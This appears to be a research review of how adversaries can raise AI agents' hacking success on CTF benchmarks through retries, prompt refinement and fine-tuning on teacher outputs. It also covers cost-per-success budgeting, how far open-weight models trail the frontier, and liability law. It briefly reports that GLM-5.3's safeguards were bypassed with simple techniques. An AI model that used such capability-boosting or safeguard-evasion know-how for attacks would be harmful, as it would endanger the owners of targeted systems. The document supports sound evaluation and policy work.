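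The reported average improvement of 23.76% is in percentage points. The three models improved from 9.75% to 51.29%, from 54.51% to 63.24%, and from 29.07% to 50.07%, which are gains of 41.54, 8.73 and 21.00 points. The average relative gain is about 171%, mostly because the first model started so low. On three sets of CTF tasks, the average gain was 10.49 points.

Li and colleagues examined 200 CyberGym tasks for the model that improved most. Before training, it submitted more than one candidate answer on 49 of them, often using the verifier's response to guide its search. After training, it submitted more than one on only 7. Training had partly replaced trial and error, which would help an attacker whose target allows few attempts. Still, none of the three trained models reached either of the top two of five levels on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a vulnerability into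 a working exploit.

### Why the gains differ

| Study | Starting model | Training data or budget | Outside help | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, self-training | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33 of its own successes | None | −1.7 points on InterCode after five epochs, within noise |
| Wallace and colleagues, reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b | 264 challenges; seven-figure budget assumed | Web browsing | Slight rise on professional CTFs, within error |
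| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | Teacher and human write-ups | +11.4 points on three CTF benchmarks |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 verified attempts | Teachers and human write-ups | +9.9 points on the same benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | Three newer Qwen models | 164,269 verified attempts | Teachers and human experts | +8.7 to +41.5 points on CyberGym |

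In the first two rows, the model learned from its own attempts and showed no clear gain, even with the budget that OpenAI assumed. In the other three, it learned from stronger models and human solutions and improved substantially. Outside help therefore explains much of the difference. A teacher can demonstrate techniques that the model never uses, which it cannot learn by training only on its own successes.

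A strong teacher is not always enough. The precursor to o3 was stronger than gpt-oss, but training on its successes had no effect. Li and colleagues found that the terse reasoning of the strongest teachers did not transfer reliably to models with fewer than about 300 billion parameters.

The teacher also does not have to be much stronger than the student. In the CTF-Dojo study, Qwen3-Coder scored 24.5% on the three benchmarks, only slightly above the untrained Qwen3-32B, yet Qwen3-32B reached 29.4% after training only on Qwen3-Coder's successes. The verifier had removed the teacher's failures, and hints from human write-ups had helped the teacher solve challenges it would otherwise have failed. Zhuo and colleagues did not test the student as its own teacher, so their results cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of these hints and a larger set of verified successes.

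The amount of data matters too. After training on about 100 attempts from the same teachers, the 14-billion-parameter model in that study scored 19.8%, below its score of 20.1% before this training, although the other two sizes improved. Wei and colleagues had a third as many examples.

The gain from training also depends on the starting model. *Cyber-Zero* includes a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that another team had specialised for software engineering, which had lowered its average score on the hacking benchmarks from 23.2% to 12.7%. After the same cyber training, the specialised version gained 13.6 points and the ordinary version gained 4.6, but the specialised version still finished slightly behind, at 26.3% to 27.9%. A large gain can therefore mean that the starting model was poor at this kind of task. The same may be true of the 41.54-point gain in *Feyospace-v1*, where the model that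 started at 54.51% improved least. The choice of starting model would also help explain OpenAI's result, since gpt-oss had already learned many of the general agent skills that CTF training can teach, even if little of its earlier training was about hacking.

Wei and colleagues exclude outside help partly because it makes it harder to tell whether the model or the external source caused the risk, which matters for legal liability. That is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but an evaluator who wants to know what attackers could do with an open-weight model has to include teachers, because attackers can use them. A compute budget may not fully account for this help, because Li and colleagues plan to publish their training data, and anyone who downloads it will spend compute on the fine-tuning but not on the teachers.

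## Comparing methods at a fixed budget and reading the 40% result

Wei and colleagues compare the five methods by how much each can raise the InterCode test score with 8 GPU-hours of compute. They put the cost at just under $36 using Amazon's rental prices, which works out to about $4.50 per GPU-hour. On the four-GPU machine that ran their agents, using 8 GPU-hours takes two hours.

The budget covers all 36 test tasks, which is about $1 per task. An attacker with only one target could spend the whole budget on it. At the average cost per attempt, that would pay for roughly 250 attempts, or somewhat fewer if failed attempts run longer than successful ones.

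### What 8 GPU-hours buy

In the paper's two measurements, the base agent solves 55.0% and 58.1% of the test tasks in a single attempt. The table shows what an adversary can add to that.

| Method | What the budget allows | Measured success on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 33 attempts of 20 rounds | 80.6% after ten attempts |
| More rounds | 5 attempts of 50 rounds | 58.1% in one attempt of 30 rounds |
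| Prompt refinement | 15 attempts | 81.4% after ten attempts |
| Self-training | One five-epoch training run, then up to 3 resamples | 53.3% in one attempt |
| Workflow refinement | 3 iterations, then the test | 63.3% in one attempt, after two iterations |

The adversary can fit 33 attempts into about 8 GPU-hours by skipping solved tasks. One pass through the full test set takes a little over one GPU-hour, so repeating every task would allow only about seven passes. But only about 15 tasks remain after the first pass and 7 after the tenth. Adding up the time for the unsolved tasks in each pass gives a total close to 8 GPU-hours. The saving depends on the verifier, since an adversary who could not tell which tasks were solved would have to repeat them all.

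Preparing the agent uses most of the budget. Self-training takes 7.1 GPU-hours: 1.68 to collect successful attempts, 4.30 to train on them and 1.12 to run the test. Each iteration of workflow refinement takes 2 GPU-hours to evaluate a workflow and 0.06 to write the next one, and the final test takes 1.33. Three iterations and the test therefore take about 7.5 GPU-hours. The nine-iteration workflow in the paper's failure analysis would have taken nearly 20 GPU-hours and cost about $89.

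Both estimates are probably too low. The 7.1 hours cover one training run with settings that already worked, but Wei and colleagues also trained for ten epochs and tried a second way of formatting the data. For workflow refinement, the estimate of 2 GPU-hours per iteration seems to include only one pass over the 54 development tasks, but they evaluated each workflow five times. A single pass took 1.68 GPU-hours when they collected training data, so five would take about 8.4, more than the entire budget.

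The comparison also understates the value of preparation, because an adversary spends that compute once and can reuse the improved agent. With thousands of similar targets instead of 36, the preparation compute per target would be negligible.

Against non-stateful targets, retries do much better than the other methods at this budget. They need no upfront compute, and each success reduces the compute needed for the next pass. Against stateful targets, where retries are impossible, the gains are much smaller. The best single-attempt result in the paper's appendix is 63.3%, after two workflow iterations. In relative terms, that is 9% above a baseline of 58%, or 15% above the lower baseline.

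### Where the 40% comes from

Wei and colleagues measure improvement against the base agent's single-attempt success rate of 0.58. A 40% relative improvement raises that rate to about 0.81 (0.58 × 1.4), a gain of 23 percentage points. Ten rounds of prompt refinement are enough to reach this level, while ten plain attempts give a 39% relative improvement.

The 40% result compares many attempts with one, so the size of the gain depends on what the evaluator was already reporting. An evaluator who published only pass@1 would have understated this agent's success against a resettable target by 23 points. With pass@10, the evaluator would have reported 80.6%, and ten refinements would add 0.8 points. When the paper came out, OpenAI was already reporting 12 attempts and Anthropic 30 for most of their challenges, so the 40% figure does not measure how far their scores fell short.

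Wei and colleagues can reasonably answer that their rule is to keep raising the limits until the score levels off. Twelve attempts would not meet that standard for their own agent, whose score was still rising after ten. But this supports running existing methods for longer. The 40% figure gives little support to the more original claim that evaluators also need to let the agent rewrite its prompts, weights or procedure.

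### Prompt refinement or plain retries

The paper concludes from its cost curves that prompt refinement has the "highest risk potential", but the failure tables in its appendix show plain attempts doing slightly better on the same budget. A budget that covers ten plain attempts covers only four or five refined ones. Ten plain attempts solved 80.6% of the tasks, while four refined attempts solved 75.3% and five solved 77.8%.

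The tables stop at ten attempts, so comparing the methods at the full budget requires an extrapolation that the paper does not include. Fitting the power law for repeated sampling to the tabulated values gives about 87% for 33 plain attempts and 85% for 15 refined ones. The second figure falls to 84% if the fit excludes the first attempt, which comes before any refinement. These values would make the relative gain 45% to 50%, consistent with the paper's "more than 40%", but they would rank plain attempts above refined ones, the reverse of the paper's ranking.

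I would not put much weight on that reversal, because the two methods are too close to rank on this evidence. The estimates differ by about one task in 36, and plain sampling could level off below refinement if the base agent can never solve some of the tasks. The default 12 rollouts are also too few for the standard pass@k formula to estimate success over 33 attempts.

### How far the result generalises

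The paper's confidence intervals leave out the choice of tasks, which matters a lot with only 36. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the gain could be as high as:

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 36) ≈ 0.07

This is the worst case for a gain that averages 0.23 and lies between 0 and 1 on every task. It would give a 95% interval of about 23 ± 14 points. The gain is real, because more attempts can never lower pass@k, but its size could be quite different on another set of tasks.

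The baseline matters too, because other teams had already done far better on this benchmark. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) described an agent that solved 81 of 85 InterCode tasks (95%), five months before Wei and colleagues posted their preprint. The agent wrote out its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through and had up to five attempts of 30 turns each. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the stronger o1-preview for planning.

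Their results also separate the effect of retries from that of a better agent. With scaffolding close to the benchmark's original, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt and 43 with ten, a relative gain of 65%. This is larger than the Princeton team's gain, but the agent started much lower. With the redesigned scaffolding and GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 tasks in at most five attempts. People made those design changes, so they fall outside the Princeton threat model, but a real attacker could copy them from the paper.

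GPT-4o's 95% does not show what the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could have reached. The *Cyber-Zero* experiments provide a closer comparison because they tested the same Qwen model, which solved 68.1% of 91 InterCode tasks before any cyber training. Starting from 68%, a final score of 81% would be a relative gain of 19%. This is only a rough guide because the tasks and scaffolding differ, but it shows how much the headline percentage depends on the starting point.

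Some of the scores may also reflect memorised flags. Turtayev and colleagues noticed their agent submitting flags that belonged to other tasks. They then asked it to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which they thought meant the tasks were easy, but they could not determine whether the models had seen the benchmark in training. If Qwen had memorised some flags, extra attempts would give it more chances to recall them, but recalled flags would be no use against a real target.

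None of this refutes the paper's main point. Wei and colleagues say their goal was to show that simple methods and little compute can produce gains, and they did show that for resettable targets. But an evaluator shouldn't add 40% to some other agent's score.

### Choosing a budget now

The budget of eight GPU-hours was deliberately small and suited a weak model on easy tasks. For current models, the company Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which AISI describes as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in four succeeds, the cost per success is $40.

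Evaluators can calculate this at several budget limits. At a very low limit, the cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. The cost falls as the limit rises, then climbs again when the extra compute mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the point of lowest cost to choose a limit.

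The lowest point is a good guide to where an attacker with many interchangeable targets would stop. An attacker who wants one particular target may spend well beyond it, because the value of success matters more than the average cost. For example, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks. The model succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and in 86.4% with a limit of $2.10.

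Kassianik and colleagues report a cost of $1.45 per solved challenge at the higher limit, but they appear to divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in one run. By Irregular's definition, the cost per success is about $0.34 at the lower limit and $0.48 at the higher one. Each additional success at the higher limit costs about $1.50. An evaluator who chose the lower limit because its average cost per success is lower would miss ten percentage points of capability that almost any attacker could afford.

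AISI's average of about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens is a sensible starting point for frontier models on harder tasks. Irregular's attempts averaged under $1 on easy challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few. The total matters more to the evaluator than the price of one attempt. Ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000 at $10 per attempt. That is little for a government institute or a large AI company, and many criminals could match it.

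Some attacks on real software already fall within this range. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of compute, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An assessment capped at $36 would not cover attacks this expensive.

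### How quickly downloadable models catch up

How much the Princeton threat model matters depends on how good downloadable models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best ones trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

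Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus attempt therefore cost as much as more than 70 V4-Pro attempts, although V4-Pro did not get as far through the network.

The research organisation Epoch AI reached a similar estimate in October 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index that combines scores from many cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

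The gap may not have widened since July, because AISI compares release dates while Epoch seems to count back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the closed models on either side of it, so by AISI's method the lag would be at the short end of its range.

A lag of about half a year means that a cyber evaluation of a new closed model also predicts the capabilities attackers will soon be able to download. Monitoring and account bans will not work on downloaded copies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but AISI also found the safeguards of earlier open-weight models easy to bypass.

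The lag is also a static measurement, because AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. AISI says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who made that effort could have a more capable agent than the published lag suggests.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that capable open-weight models speed up existing cyber risks rather than create a sudden new level of danger. He points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit must still get people to visit a malicious website. He wrote this after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October and admitted to being nervous about his position. His objection is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage, but the score still depends on the adversary's budget.

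### Foreseeable modifications and the law

Wei and colleagues chose a compute budget partly because of legal liability. Negligence in US tort law depends in part on whether a harm was foreseeable. They argue that the range of capabilities an adversary could cheaply reach may be more relevant to foreseeability than a single test score. If a developer knows that $36 of compute makes an agent much more capable, the developer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected the modification.

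The argument is plausible, but it covers only part of a negligence case. A court would also have to consider whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the model caused the harm. The paper's ban on outside help makes causation clearer, but an attacker's use of stronger models and human write-ups is foreseeable too.

Wei and colleagues also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have treated models fine-tuned with less than a specified amount of compute as "covered model derivatives", subject to the same rules as the original model. The paper's results suggest a problem for any law that counts only fine-tuning compute, because retries and prompt refinement produced the headline gain without changing the model's weights.

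CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter as guidance on testing models against foreseeable harms. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must use rigorous methods such as adversarial testing and decide whether risks are acceptable before they continue, with a safety margin built into the risk tiers.

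A dynamic assessment could help set that margin. If a developer finds that a realistic adversary can raise an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, a margin of 5 points below a danger threshold is too small. The developer would need to measure the gain on its own model, with the tools and budget a likely adversary would have.
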